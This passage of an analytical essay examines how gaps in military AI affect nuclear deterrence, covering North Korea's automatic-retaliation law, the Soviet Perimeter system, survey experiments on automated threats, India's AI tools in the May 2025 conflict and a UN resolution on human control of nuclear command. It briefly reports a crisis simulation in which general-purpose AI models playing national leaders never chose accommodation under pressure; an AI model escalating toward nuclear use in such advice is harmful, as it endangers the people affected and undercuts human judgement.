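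| Attacker's chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers needed for two expected survivors | Chance that none survives | Years to make the extra warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 11% | – |
| 90% | 20 | 12% | 0.6–1.4 |
| 95% | 40 | 13% | 1.7–4.3 |
| 99% | 200 | 13% | 11–27 |

Each launcher also needs a missile, a trained crew, a secure radio and somewhere to hide. At 99 per cent, the state would need at least twice as many warheads as North Korea has today, which Han puts at 60 to 100.

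These figures assume that the attacker can strike 40 launchers as effectively as 10. If it has only 20 missiles, each with a 78 per cent chance of destroying its target, it can fire two at each of 10 launchers, which gives the 95 per cent in the table. Against 14 launchers, it can fire two missiles at only six of them and one at each of the other eight, so about two launchers survive. The weaker state then needs only four extra launchers, rather than 30, until the attacker buys more missiles. Expansion therefore costs less against a rival that is short of missiles than against one that can keep building them.

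China is expanding its arsenal on a scale that no smaller nuclear power could match. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) expect it to grow to around 1,500 warheads by 2035. Missiles that a state builds against one rival may also reach others, which may then build more of their own. A build-up also takes years, so a rival has time to consider attacking while the force is still small, which is Powell's commitment problem with the roles reversed. Such an attack is very risky, however, if the small force can deliver even one or two warheads.

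### Dispersal and higher alert

A lagging state can instead try to reduce the chance that each launcher is destroyed. Crews can drive launchers out of their known garrisons and hide them, using nets and decoys. If this dispersal raised each launcher's chance of survival from 5 to 20 per cent, a force of 10 could expect as many survivors as a force of 40 that had not dispersed. The state can also raise its alert level, so that missiles already carry their warheads and crews can fire at short notice.

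North Korea's 2022 law provides for the regular readiness of its nuclear forces, according to a summary of KCNA's *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated* (2022). Constant readiness tires crews and wears out vehicles, and a launcher on the road is easier to detect than one in a tunnel. A state that normally stores its warheads separately must also hand them to field units, where more people could fire, damage or lose one.

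An alert may also rest on a mistake. In 1983 the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to Able Archer, a NATO exercise. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how a computer program called VRYAN contributed to the scare. The Soviets had built it to estimate the risk of an American first strike, but they fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing fears. A lagging state with poor intelligence could repeat the error with a modern model, because better software cannot make up for evidence that analysts leave out.

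### New delivery systems

Russia is developing nuclear-powered cruise missiles, underwater drones, hypersonic glide vehicles and a nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapon. Schwartz and Horowitz describe these as ways around missile defences. They are more useful to a state that fears interception than to one that fears losing its launchers in a first strike. If defences would stop half of the surviving missiles, a weapon that avoids them doubles the number of warheads that arrive. But 10 launchers, each with a 5 per cent chance of surviving the first strike, would still deliver only half a warhead on average.

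An uncrewed submarine or bomber might also help with survival. Horowitz points out that such craft could stay at sea or in the air for months, which would suit a state with few submarines or aircraft. But nobody aboard can question an order or notice that something has gone wrong. In 2016 the head of the US Air Force's Global Strike Command said he wanted a crew in the new B-21 bomber, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons. Russia has shown more interest in uncrewed systems, but outsiders disagree about how close its Poseidon drone is to deployment.

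North Korea has concentrated on its own region. According to Han, it has developed short-range missiles and cruise missiles for battlefield use and rehearses nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts. Such strikes could destroy some of the forces that would hunt its launchers. But a short-range weapon has to sit fairly near the front, where its crew may lose it early in a war, so commanders there would want permission to fire before that happened.

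### Help from an ally

An ally can supply technology, share intelligence or threaten to join a war. North Korea has a strategic partnership treaty with Russia, which Han regards as a de facto military alliance. He also thinks China sees the North Korean arsenal as a useful counterweight to American influence. If Russia shared data from its warning satellites, North Korea could detect an attack during the years before it has capable satellites of its own.

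This makes the lagging state dependent on its ally. President Charles de Gaulle of France doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris", and North Korea has at least as much reason to doubt that Russia would risk Moscow for Pyongyang. An ally that supplies warning data also gains influence over when a crisis seems serious enough for a launch. Han also warns that support from Russia and China emboldens North Korea.

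### Less time to decide

Leaders have roughly the missile's flight time to decide, minus the time needed to detect and confirm the attack and to send an order and launch. Suppose confirmation takes four minutes and the launch takes six. An intercontinental missile that flies for 30 minutes leaves 20 minutes for the decision. A missile that arrives in ten minutes leaves none, so the government has to decide in advance what it will do.

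AI can shorten the period before a rival launches a missile, though it cannot make the missile fly much faster. If planners need days to choose targets and assign weapons, the other side may notice the preparations. Software that does this work in minutes removes much of that warning. Horowitz adds that AI may speed up conventional war so much that a state fears losing before it can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. He expects such fears to encourage launch on warning and the delegation of launch authority. People under time pressure also rely more on quick, intuitive judgement, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1 thinking.

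A state that launches on warning fires before the enemy's weapons land. Its launchers no longer have to survive the attack, so the enemy gains much less by finding them. But launching on warning requires satellites and radars that most smaller powers lack, and it makes a false alarm far more dangerous. In 1983, the Soviet system that Stanislav Petrov was monitoring reported five American missiles with its highest level of confidence. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) recounts that the system's satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for a launch. A state with only one source of warning would have no second source to check such a report against.

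AI could restore some of the time leaders have to decide. If it cut the time needed to confirm a warning from four minutes to two, they would have two more minutes to think. Nazir and Imtiaz favour a "default-to-delay" design, in which unusual data makes the warning system slow down instead of raising the alarm faster. This would suit Britain, which can wait to respond because it has a submarine at sea. A government that expects to lose its launchers in ten minutes may fear the delay as much as the attack, and an enemy could deliberately cause a delay by feeding the system unusual data.

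A lagging state might also ask an off-the-shelf model for advice. Nazir and Imtiaz describe a crisis simulation from early 2026 in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played national leaders. None chose accommodation or withdrawal under acute pressure. Like the earlier simulations, this one tested general-purpose models, so it does not prove Nazir and Imtiaz's claim that AI systems ignore the taboo on nuclear use. But it is a reason to be wary of relying on off-the-shelf models, the cheapest option. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge and experience of AI were more likely to trust it too much, and a lagging state may have more such people in its command posts.

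### Delegation and North Korea's nuclear law

If Kim Jong Un alone can order a nuclear strike, an enemy may be able to prevent one by killing him, even without finding any of North Korea's launchers. Other governments have dealt with this problem by giving someone else launch authority in advance. US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did so for various circumstances. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), an analysis on 38 North, a website about North Korea, describes five arrangements that Kim could choose.

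| Arrangement | What happens if Kim cannot give orders | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Units carry out a plan he approved earlier | Enemies have a strong reason to target Kim, and the plan is inflexible |
| Devolution | A named successor at another command centre decides | The successor may challenge Kim in peacetime or decline to retaliate |
| Delegation | Commanders work out the details, but only if he has already ordered a launch | Kim may give the order too late, or so early that he loses control of the crisis |
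| Pre-delegation | Commanders may fire under conditions he has set | Officers who misunderstand the situation may fire by mistake |
| Hybrid | Front-line commanders may fire short-range weapons, but not long-range ones | A few front-line units could start a nuclear war |

In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law that gives Kim "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. If an enemy attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* notes that the automatic strike was new, though Kim already had sole authority. The law also allows nuclear use in response to a non-nuclear attack on the leadership.

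People could still carry out a launch that the law calls "automatic", since the same law says that officials appointed by Kim will assist him from the decision to its execution. 38 North concludes that the law comes closest to the automatic arrangement, probably with a prepared order to fire whatever weapons are available from preselected sites at preselected targets. This spares Kim from naming a successor or trusting his generals, whom he has replaced exceptionally often. But if he doubts that the order would get through in a war, he has a reason to fire first. A conventional strike that happened to cut a command link might also set off the plan, even if the attacker did not intend to kill him.

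North Korea went further in March 2026, when it adopted a revised constitution. Article 89 lets Kim delegate nuclear use to the command of the nuclear forces, according to Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*. Cole's *North Korea drops new constitution* (2026) reports that the government put the text online in November. The wording on the automatic strike matches the 2022 law, although some accounts, including IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?*, present it as part of the 2026 revision. The new element is the constitutional power to delegate, which means that retaliation could depend on an official's judgement as well as on a plan that Kim approved beforehand.

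### Perimeter and automatic launch

A machine would solve part of Kim Jong Un's problem because it cannot plot against him or disobey out of fear. Horowitz argues that autocrats who distrust their soldiers may welcome AI because it reduces the number of people between the leader and the weapons.

The best-known precedent is the Soviet Perimeter system. Once officers switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it would have passed launch authority to a junior official in a protected bunker. Most accounts say it would also have fired rockets that broadcast the launch order to missile crews across the country.

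Perimeter followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. Experts disagree about how it worked. Horowitz notes doubts about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, although he and Schwartz write elsewhere that it was fully deployed. On the usual account, it was safer than launch on warning in one respect, because it required an actual explosion rather than just a report of missiles in flight. Leaders who trusted it could have waited when a warning was doubtful.

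An AI system that fired on warning would lose that advantage, and hackers might deceive it or switch it off. In war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics, many players who could exploit a flaw in their opponent's nuclear command network did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. A lagging state that automated its forces could therefore give a state that leads in cyber operations a new target.

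### An experiment on automated threats

Automation might also make a nuclear threat more believable, because a leader may back down when it is time to act, but a computer will not unless someone has programmed it to. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car, so that only the other driver can swerve.

Three British surveys tested the idea. All participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, but did not mention nuclear weapons. Participants then read a version in which he threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. In one variant, Putin kept control of the launch. In the other, an AI system would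 launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 participants, each of whom read one of the two variants. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. It left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because it might have exaggerated the difference between the variants. In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament read both variants in random order.

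An open nuclear threat had a clear effect, whether a person or an automated system controlled the launch. In the first survey, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Russia's line rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The table shows the additional effect of automation when the threat was open.

| Effect of automation | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs |
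|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia carries out the threat | Up 12.3 points | Up | Up 0.6 points, not significant |
| Willingness to cross Russia's line | Down; 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Down, not significant | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Up | Up 1.6 points, not significant |

The MPs are the most interesting group because they are closest to real decisions. They thought an automated launch was hardly more likely than one Putin controlled, but they were less willing to risk it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, which nobody can bargain with. The MPs may also have expected voters to forgive them more easily for yielding to a machine. In their August 2026 article, the two researchers write that automation made the threats more credible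 and respondents more willing to back down. Among the MPs, only the second claim holds, and it rests on a 9-point difference, or about ten people in a sample of 117.

Participants also read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the automated system was on, which Russia would find hard to prove in a real crisis. The surveys covered only British reactions to Russia and did not include an explicit threat to use conventional weapons for comparison. The scenario also concerned a state that wanted to keep conquered territory, whereas a lagging state mainly wants to deter an attack on its own weapons and leaders. Other governments already find a threat to retaliate for such an attack easier to believe, so automation might add less credibility.

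An open nuclear threat also has longer-term drawbacks. In the public surveys, it increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, whether or not the launch was automated. A state that won one confrontation this way might face a better-armed opponent in the next.

### Confidence in a second strike

In his main argument, Horowitz predicts that states that trust their second-strike capability will avoid dangerous uses of AI, because they have little to gain from faster or more automatic retaliation. States that fear losing their weapons or leaders have more to gain, so he expects them to be more willing to take such risks. He accepts that there is little evidence for this yet. The table compares his prediction with what six states have said or done.

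| State | Likely confidence in its second strike | Evidence | Support for Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High | Promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for nuclear use | Good |
| United Kingdom | High | Joined the United States and France in a similar statement in 2022 | Good |
| Russia | High against a first strike, given its large arsenal | Poseidon; interest in uncrewed bombers | Poor, without a further explanation |
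| China | Historically low, now rising | Agreed with the United States in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons | Unclear |
| North Korea | Low | A law on automatic retaliation, but with officials involved | Partial |
| Pakistan | Low | Warned the UN General Assembly about AI in nuclear weapon systems | Poor so far |

Horowitz attributes Russia's behavior to its conventional military weakness relative to the United States, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it adds a second cause alongside arsenal size. The argument could then be used to predict either caution or risk-taking by a state with a large arsenal and a weak army, unless Horowitz specifies in advance which factor matters more. Regime type also complicates the comparison. The United States and Britain are democracies, while Russia and North Korea are autocracies whose leaders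 may want automation because they distrust their own officers.

Pakistan's statement is only a declaration, but so are the American and British promises. Weak states also have reason to be cautious. An accidental launch by Pakistan or North Korea could bring about the destruction that its deterrent exists to prevent, and neither state has much money for testing software. Horowitz's argument is more convincing about which states will be tempted to automate than about which will do so.

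### Causes other than AI

Most of the measures described here predate modern AI or have other stated causes. Perimeter dates from the Cold War. France gave reasons other than AI when it announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal. An AI gap would also be a weak explanation, because France has better access to American chips than Russia does and is unlikely to lag behind it in military AI. Russia developed its new delivery systems in response to missile defences, which worried it long before machine learning could improve them.

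North Korea's stated reasons concern attacks on its leadership. *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes* reports that in 2022 Kim cited Kill Chain, South Korea's plan to strike first if a North Korean attack seems imminent. Bulin links the 2026 constitution to the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January and to the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in February. The February attack, which Israel carried out with American support, also killed about 40 senior military officials.

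AI may still have played a part that no official mentioned. In the Czech news article *Pokud Kima zabijí, udeříme jadernými zbraněmi, hrozí KLDR* (Lidovky.cz), the Korea specialist Andrei Lankov says Pyongyang most fears information from satellites. Software that analyzes satellite images faster would add to that fear. But North Korea would have reason to worry about the satellites even if humans analyzed every image.

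China's new missile silos are harder to interpret, because they could be a response to a rival's improving detection or have been built for other reasons. Satellites can photograph fixed silos, which makes them seem an odd response to better detection. But a government that no longer trusted its mobile launchers to stay hidden might well build hundreds of silos to force an attacker to aim at all of them. A change in launcher routines soon after a rival introduced a particular AI system would be much better evidence that AI was the cause, but governments keep those routines secret.

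## India and Pakistan since the conflict of May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and the Indian Army says it used AI for intelligence, planning and targeting. The conflict is the best available test of how an AI gap affects nuclear-armed rivals at war, but most of the evidence about the AI comes from the Indian side, and nobody outside the two governments can check it.

### Budgets, programmes and suppliers

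India's defence budget for 2025–26 is about $81 billion and Pakistan's is about $9 billion. India's economy is more than nine times the size of Pakistan's. But India must also guard a disputed border with China. Before Indian and Chinese troops clashed in Ladakh in 2020, 12 Indian divisions faced China and 25 faced Pakistan. India has since moved two of its four strike corps, the formations it keeps for large offensives, to the Chinese front. Its air force has 29 of its 42 authorised fighter squadrons. The gap in strength near the border between India and Pakistan is therefore much smaller than the gap in their budgets.

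India earmarks little money for military AI. Financial Express' *Is AI taking over modern warfare?* puts the figure at 400 crore (4 billion) rupees a year, which is less than $50 million, or about 0.06 per cent of the defence budget. Actual spending is probably higher, because armed forces also buy AI built into radars, drones and gun sights. India's civilian AI programme, approved in 2024, is worth about $1.25 billion. By comparison, Pakistan set up a national robotics centre in 2018 for $1.67 million.

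The table draws mainly on *AI Arms Race And Strategic Stability Between India And Pakistan* (Mirza and Mujahid, 2025), published in the journal of a policy institute in Islamabad. Mirza teaches at a university in Islamabad, and Mujahid is affiliated with one in Berlin.

| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Main bodies | Defence AI Council and Defence AI Project Agency; Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics | Air force Center for Artificial Intelligence and Computing (2020); Army Center of Emerging Technologies (2022) |
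| Reported systems | 140 AI-based surveillance systems on its borders; swarming drones; Akashteer air-defence network | Programmes for merging sensor data and for electronic warfare; armed drones |
| Main foreign suppliers and partners | United States, Israel, France, Russia | China, Turkey |
| Rank in the Global AI Index | 10th | 76th |

Some of these entries are weaker evidence than others. The index ranks countries' national AI capacity, not that of their armed forces. Mirza and Mujahid use the term AI loosely, for instance describing Pakistan's Shaheen-III ballistic missile as equipped with AI without explaining what the AI does. Their claim that India's swarming drones can attack nuclear delivery vehicles in particular is unverified, although it shows what Pakistani analysts fear.

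### The four days

On 22 April 2025, attackers killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. *Operation Sindoor Declassified* (Shrivastav, 2026) reports that Indian planners cut 34 possible targets to nine, all of which India described as terrorist camps, and that Prime Minister Narendra Modi approved the plan on 30 April. India struck on the night of 6–7 May and called the campaign Operation Sindoor. In the air battle that followed, the two sides fired long-range missiles at each other without any fighter crossing the border. Pakistan claims to have shot down six Indian aircraft. India's military chief later admitted losses, but the number remains disputed.

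Over the next few days, both sides used hundreds of drones and loitering munitions, which circle in search of a target and then dive onto it. Asianet Newsable, reporting on SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, says there were also cyber operations, the first known in an armed conflict between the two countries. On 10 May India struck air bases deep inside Pakistan. Vasudeva and Sahgal (2025), writing for an Indian military think tank, say the strikes hit 12 airfields, a drone base and a suspected command post. Pakistan fired Fatah-I and Fatah-II missiles at Indian bases, and the two governments agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

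In *Stability under Pressure*, an explicitly Pakistani view written for a French research institute, Akhtar (2026) reports that almost 70 people died in the conflict and attributes the ceasefire largely to American diplomacy. Vasudeva and Sahgal write that Pakistan urgently sought the ceasefire after the strikes on its airfields.

### The Indian Army's AI tools

Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the Indian army's information systems during the conflict, described its AI tools at a briefing in October 2025. According to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), the army used about 23 applications to build a shared picture of operations, intelligence and supplies. AI merged data from many sensors, and small language models helped analyse it. Officers also used AI to assess threats, review the previous three hours of fighting and produce heat maps showing where to send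 resources.

A weather application helped the artillery fire accurately at long range. Rediff reports that it forecast the weather 72 hours ahead, while ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* gives 48 hours. Sahni said that humans remained in the loop throughout. Most of what he described was decision support, not autonomous weapons.

One tool that matters more for nuclear deterrence is a model the army trained on 26 years of electronic intelligence about Pakistan's sensors, including their frequencies, signatures and the units that operated them. Sahni said that the model, combined with live data, could work out with 94 per cent accuracy where a gun or missile unit would be along the border.

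Others described that figure differently when they repeated it. The Tribune's headline, *With AI help, hit Pak assets with 94% accuracy in Op Sindoor*, presents it as a rate of successful hits, though the article refers to locating targets. In Asia Times, the researcher Saima Afzal refers to 20 years of data instead of 26 and infers that the system may misidentify a small share of targets. None of these reports gives the number of predictions the army checked, how close a prediction had to be to count as correct, or the number of false alarms. Without those details, readers cannot tell from the figure whether the system is excellent or mediocre.

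Even on a generous reading, the figure is far too low for a disarming strike. If the model had a 94 per cent chance of locating each of Pakistan's 24 Shaheen-II launchers, independently of the others, it would miss one or two on average and have only a 23 per cent chance of locating all 24. The real chance would probably be much lower, because a model trained on electronic signals works best against units that transmit regularly, and a launcher crew far from the border can keep its radio off. The model would be more useful against air-defence radars, which have to transmit to work. Destroying those radars would make it easier for Indian drones to search for launchers.

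Other official claims are vaguer. According to NDTV's *At Davos, IT Minister Says Homegrown AI Played Key Role In Defence*, India's information technology minister said in January 2026 that an Indian AI model had produced "phenomenal" results in a recent operation. He did not name the operation or the model.

General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff during the conflict, emphasized a different point in an interview with Bhattacharjya (2026) for *Op Sindoor*. He said India won partly because it knew at once where its strikes had landed and what Pakistan had achieved, while Pakistan was "completely blind" for days. He did not mention AI in that answer. Good satellites, drones and human analysts could account for much of the advantage he described.

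AI is also unlikely to have been essential for choosing the main targets. The nine sites that India attacked first were in fixed locations, as were the airfields, and Modi had approved the plan for the first attack a week earlier. Afzal argues that AI shortened the time between detection and attack and so left less room for political judgement. Sahni said that AI sped up the army's targeting, but this does not show that the prime minister's decision was hurried.

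There is even less evidence that Pakistan used AI. Mirza and Mujahid write that "it is believed" Pakistan made effective use of cognitive electronic warfare, which uses machine learning to help recognise and counter enemy signals. India's government press office, PIB, claims instead that Indian aircraft bypassed and jammed Pakistan's Chinese-supplied air defences and completed their mission in 23 minutes. Neither government has published data that would show which account is correct.

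### Two accounts of who won

The May 2025 conflict may have increased the uncertainty that Fearon describes, even though a war ought to reduce it by showing each side what the other can do. Chauhan believes that India controlled the escalation and stopped when it chose. In *Deterrence in Transition*, published in the journal of a Pakistani military university, Waseem, Wasay and Jamil (2026) conclude that Pakistan disrupted India's plan for fast operations and re-established conventional deterrence. If each government accepts its own side's account, both may enter the next crisis expecting the other to back down.

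Chauhan's recollections also bear on SIPRI's concern that a leading state may become bolder. He told Bhattacharjya that Pakistan asked to talk at 9:30 a.m. on 10 May, and that India kept attacking so that its margin of victory would be "absolute". He has also said that India approved further strikes on Sargodha, the site of a major air base, after that request, according to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026). Chauhan has an interest in presenting India as fully in control. But if his account is right, India's commanders used their better information to keep fighting while Pakistan did not know how its own attacks had gone.

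### The strikes near nuclear sites

Kimball warns in his Arms Control Association article that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting plans could attack infrastructure related to nuclear weapons and provoke nuclear retaliation. He adds, without giving a source, that India launched "such an attack" in 2025. He is therefore claiming both that India hit nuclear-related sites and that it used autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting to do so.

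SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, as quoted by The Tribune, supports the first claim, at least for air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. But there may not have been warheads at those bases, because Pakistan probably keeps all of its warheads in storage.

The dispute is mainly about Kirana Hills, a site 10 kilometres north of Sargodha that Indian media describe as a nuclear facility. A long-standing agreement bars India and Pakistan from attacking each other's nuclear installations. On 12 May 2025, according to The Wire, Air Marshal A. K. Bharti denied striking the hills and thanked a journalist for telling him that they housed nuclear installations. Three days later, The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA* (2025) reported a statement by the International Atomic Energy Agency that, on the information available to it, no Pakistani nuclear facility had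 leaked radiation. The statement is independent evidence against serious damage to nuclear material, but a weapon could have landed on a hillside without causing a leak.

In August 2026 Chauhan said that an Indian loitering munition might have hit the Kirana Hills, but maintained that India had not targeted them. He said India had sent loitering munitions towards Sargodha to look for radars, and that these come down after about two hours if they find nothing. He suggested that one hitting a hill might explain images of smoke in the Pakistani media (The Week (2026); The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills?* (2026)). NDTV's *One Year Of Operation Sindoor* (2026) mentions satellite images of damage at the air base in Sargodha, but none of damage to the hills.

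Kimball is therefore right that India struck bases with probable nuclear roles, but his second claim remains unproven. A munition that searches for radars has some autonomy, but it can home in on their signals without machine learning. Chauhan did not say that AI had chosen the targets.

If Chauhan's explanation is correct, the incident was nearly a case of inadvertent escalation, because India hit a sensitive nuclear site with a weapon sent to find something else, and Pakistan could have mistaken this for an attack on its arsenal. A former American official told the *New York Times* that the strikes could be read as a warning, according to NDTV. SIPRI cautioned in 2025 that strikes on nuclear-related military infrastructure, together with disinformation, had nearly turned the conflict into a nuclear crisis, according to ThePrint's *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear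 crisis*. AI played some part in the disinformation, and Akhtar notes that AI-aided fakes made events harder to verify.

Pakistan nevertheless responded with conventional weapons. Akhtar writes that it did not even convene its National Command Authority, the body that controls its nuclear weapons, despite rumours that it would. This is evidence against the idea that any strike on a base with a nuclear role will push a lagging state towards nuclear use. It does not show how Pakistan would react if India began to destroy its mobile launchers, because no account suggests that India tried to.

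### Pakistan's rocket force and Chinese weapons

In August 2025 Pakistan announced an Army Rocket Force Command for conventional missiles. Its Fatah series runs from the Fatah-1, with a range of 140 kilometres, to the Fatah-4, with a range of 750 kilometres, which Pakistan tested in May 2026. Akhtar argues that the new command lets Pakistan answer a limited Indian strike without threatening to use nuclear weapons, and that a separate command makes the distinction between conventional and nuclear missiles clearer.

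That would help only if India could tell the missiles apart. The conventional Fatah-2 has a range of 290 to 400 kilometres, and the nuclear-capable Ghaznavi has a range of about 300. An Indian radar operator tracking a missile of that class cannot determine what it carries. Better Indian surveillance might make Pakistan safer if it allowed India to recognise a Fatah launcher and rule out a nuclear attack. But India could use the same surveillance to identify Pakistan's nuclear launchers.

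Much of Pakistan's other equipment comes from China. Its air force used Chinese J-10C fighters and PL-15 missiles in May 2025, and its air defences include Chinese HQ-9 systems. Its navy is acquiring eight Chinese-designed submarines. Sahni accused China of giving Pakistan "overt and covert" support during the conflict, according to ThePrint, but did not say what the covert support was. Pakistan's budget is a ninth of India's, and buying a system that another country has already developed is much cheaper than matching India's research.

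The table sorts Pakistan's main measures by the Indian capability that each one answers.

| Pakistani measure | What it mainly answers | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Army Rocket Force Command | Limited conventional strikes | Weak |
| Chinese fighters and air defences | Indian aircraft and missiles | Weak |
| Ababeel missile, designed for several warheads | Missile defence | Weak |
| Babur-3 missile for submarines | Threats to weapons on land | Partial, since better surveillance adds to the threat |
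| Dispersal, mobility and concealment | Surveillance and precision strikes | Strong where AI speeds up the search |
| Air force AI centre and electronic warfare | Networked sensors and weapons | Strong |

Pakistan probably does not have the Babur-3 in service. Waseem and colleagues write that Pakistan fielded it in 2017, but Akhtar says it is still in development, and the Indian analyst Rakesh Sood describes its deployment as a future plan.

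Most of these measures would make sense even if India had no military AI. The rocket force does not hide Shaheen-II launchers and could at most protect them indirectly, by threatening the airfields from which India would search for them. Akhtar presents conventional strength as the main lesson of May 2025 and lists AI-enabled surveillance as one pressure alongside drones, precision weapons and missile defence.

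### Following India or converging with it

Mirza and Mujahid argue that India leads an AI arms race and forces Pakistan to follow. The dates are consistent with this, since India set up its Defence AI Council in 2019 and the Pakistani air force and army opened their AI centres in 2020 and 2022. But Pakistan could also have been copying China or the United States, which were adopting military AI at the same time. Mirza and Mujahid admit that India has been slow to integrate AI into its most important systems. They also describe how Pakistan shot down Rafale fighters that, in their words, had AI features, which is hard to reconcile with simple Indian superiority.

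Afzal, a doctoral student at a German university, thinks India and Pakistan are converging. India draws on American technology and Pakistan on Chinese, but she sees both building systems that speed up decisions in a crisis. Her evidence shows that they are moving in the same direction, but it doesn't show that they have reached the same level, because Pakistan could build the same kinds of system as India and still be far behind.

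The two accounts differ most over what would make the region safer. Mirza and Mujahid worry that India could exhaust Pakistan in a costly arms race, so for them a narrower gap between the two countries should help. If Afzal is right, two equally fast and confident forces could still start a nuclear crisis without meaning to. The May 2025 conflict does not show which account is right. India's army had AI tools that Pakistan has not claimed to match, but Pakistan's air force did well enough with Chinese aircraft to make India change its tactics.

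In *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, a commentary published by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Khan (2026) agrees that the Pakistan Army invests in AI mainly to counter India's growing advantage. Khan, an independent analyst formerly at the Stimson Center, describes a Pakistani air force exercise in February 2026 in which crewed aircraft operated alongside strike drones in an AI-enabled network. She mainly argues that AI in conventional forces can put a nuclear-armed rival under pressure to act first, even if neither side uses AI in nuclear command.

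The loitering munition that may have hit Kirana Hills fits her argument well because it belonged to India's conventional forces. She also expects automation to leave commanders only seconds to verify a threat and to make them trust a machine's output too readily. No public account of May 2025 shows either happening, and the important political decisions took hours or days. But both air forces are now automating more of their defences, so the next crisis could be faster.

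### The chain from China to Pakistan

India's military AI worries Pakistan, but India does not build it only with Pakistan in mind. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Sood (2026), a former Indian diplomat, describes "a nuclear chain of loosely linked dyads". China measures itself mainly against the United States, India against China as well as Pakistan, and Pakistan against India. SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, as quoted by Free Press Journal, finds India increasingly focused on weapons that can reach all of China. Akhtar accepts the link from the Pakistani side, writing that the global nuclear arms race could affect Pakistan indirectly because India reacts to China.

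A limit that suits one pair may therefore be unacceptable to the other. Suppose China has 200 satellites that can help find mobile launchers, India has 50 and Pakistan has 5. These numbers are illustrative, though 50 matches the number of surveillance satellites India reportedly plans.

| Limit | India against China | India against Pakistan | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A quarter as many | Ten times as many | Pakistan fears for its launchers |
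| 20 each for India and Pakistan | A tenth as many | At most four times as many, and equal if Pakistan builds to the limit | India falls further behind China |
| 100 for China, 50 for India | Half as many | Ten times as many | Pakistan gains nothing, and China falls behind the United States |
| 50 each for all three | Equal | Ten times as many, unless Pakistan can afford more | China gives up three-quarters of its satellites |

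Each limit in the table faces a serious objection from at least one state. Adding the United States might satisfy China, but the agreement would then need four governments to agree, and Russia would probably want to be involved too.

India's lag behind China in military AI is less likely to cause a nuclear crisis than Pakistan's lag behind India, because China and India both say they will not use nuclear weapons first, whereas Pakistan reserves the right to do so and keeps its threshold deliberately vague. Sood notes that neither China nor India made nuclear threats after their 2020 clash. Yet to give Pakistan the reassurance it wants, India has to accept its own lag behind China.

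Limits tied to location would avoid some of this difficulty. India would lose little against China by keeping its short-range missiles away from the Pakistani border, because missiles based there could not reach important Chinese targets. Satellites are harder to restrict by location, since one that passes over Tibet can also pass over Pakistan. Software is even harder to restrict. Sahni said that the army would deploy its AI tools along all of India's borders when required, so if India promised not to use them against Pakistan, it could keep using them on the Chinese front and quickly bring them back.

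## Which states ask for rules and which resist

Of the nine nuclear-armed states, six voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and three abstained. The United States, which leads the world in AI, voted the same way as North Korea, which cannot legally buy advanced American chips without a licence. Unequal access to AI therefore cannot by itself explain which states want rules.

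### Resolution 80/23

Mexico proposed the text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, and the Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23. Such resolutions are not legally binding, even when phrased as demands.

In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demands that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own, and to tell other governments how they carry out those policies, as far as national security allows. The Assembly also calls for confidence-building measures and puts the subject on its agenda for autumn 2026.

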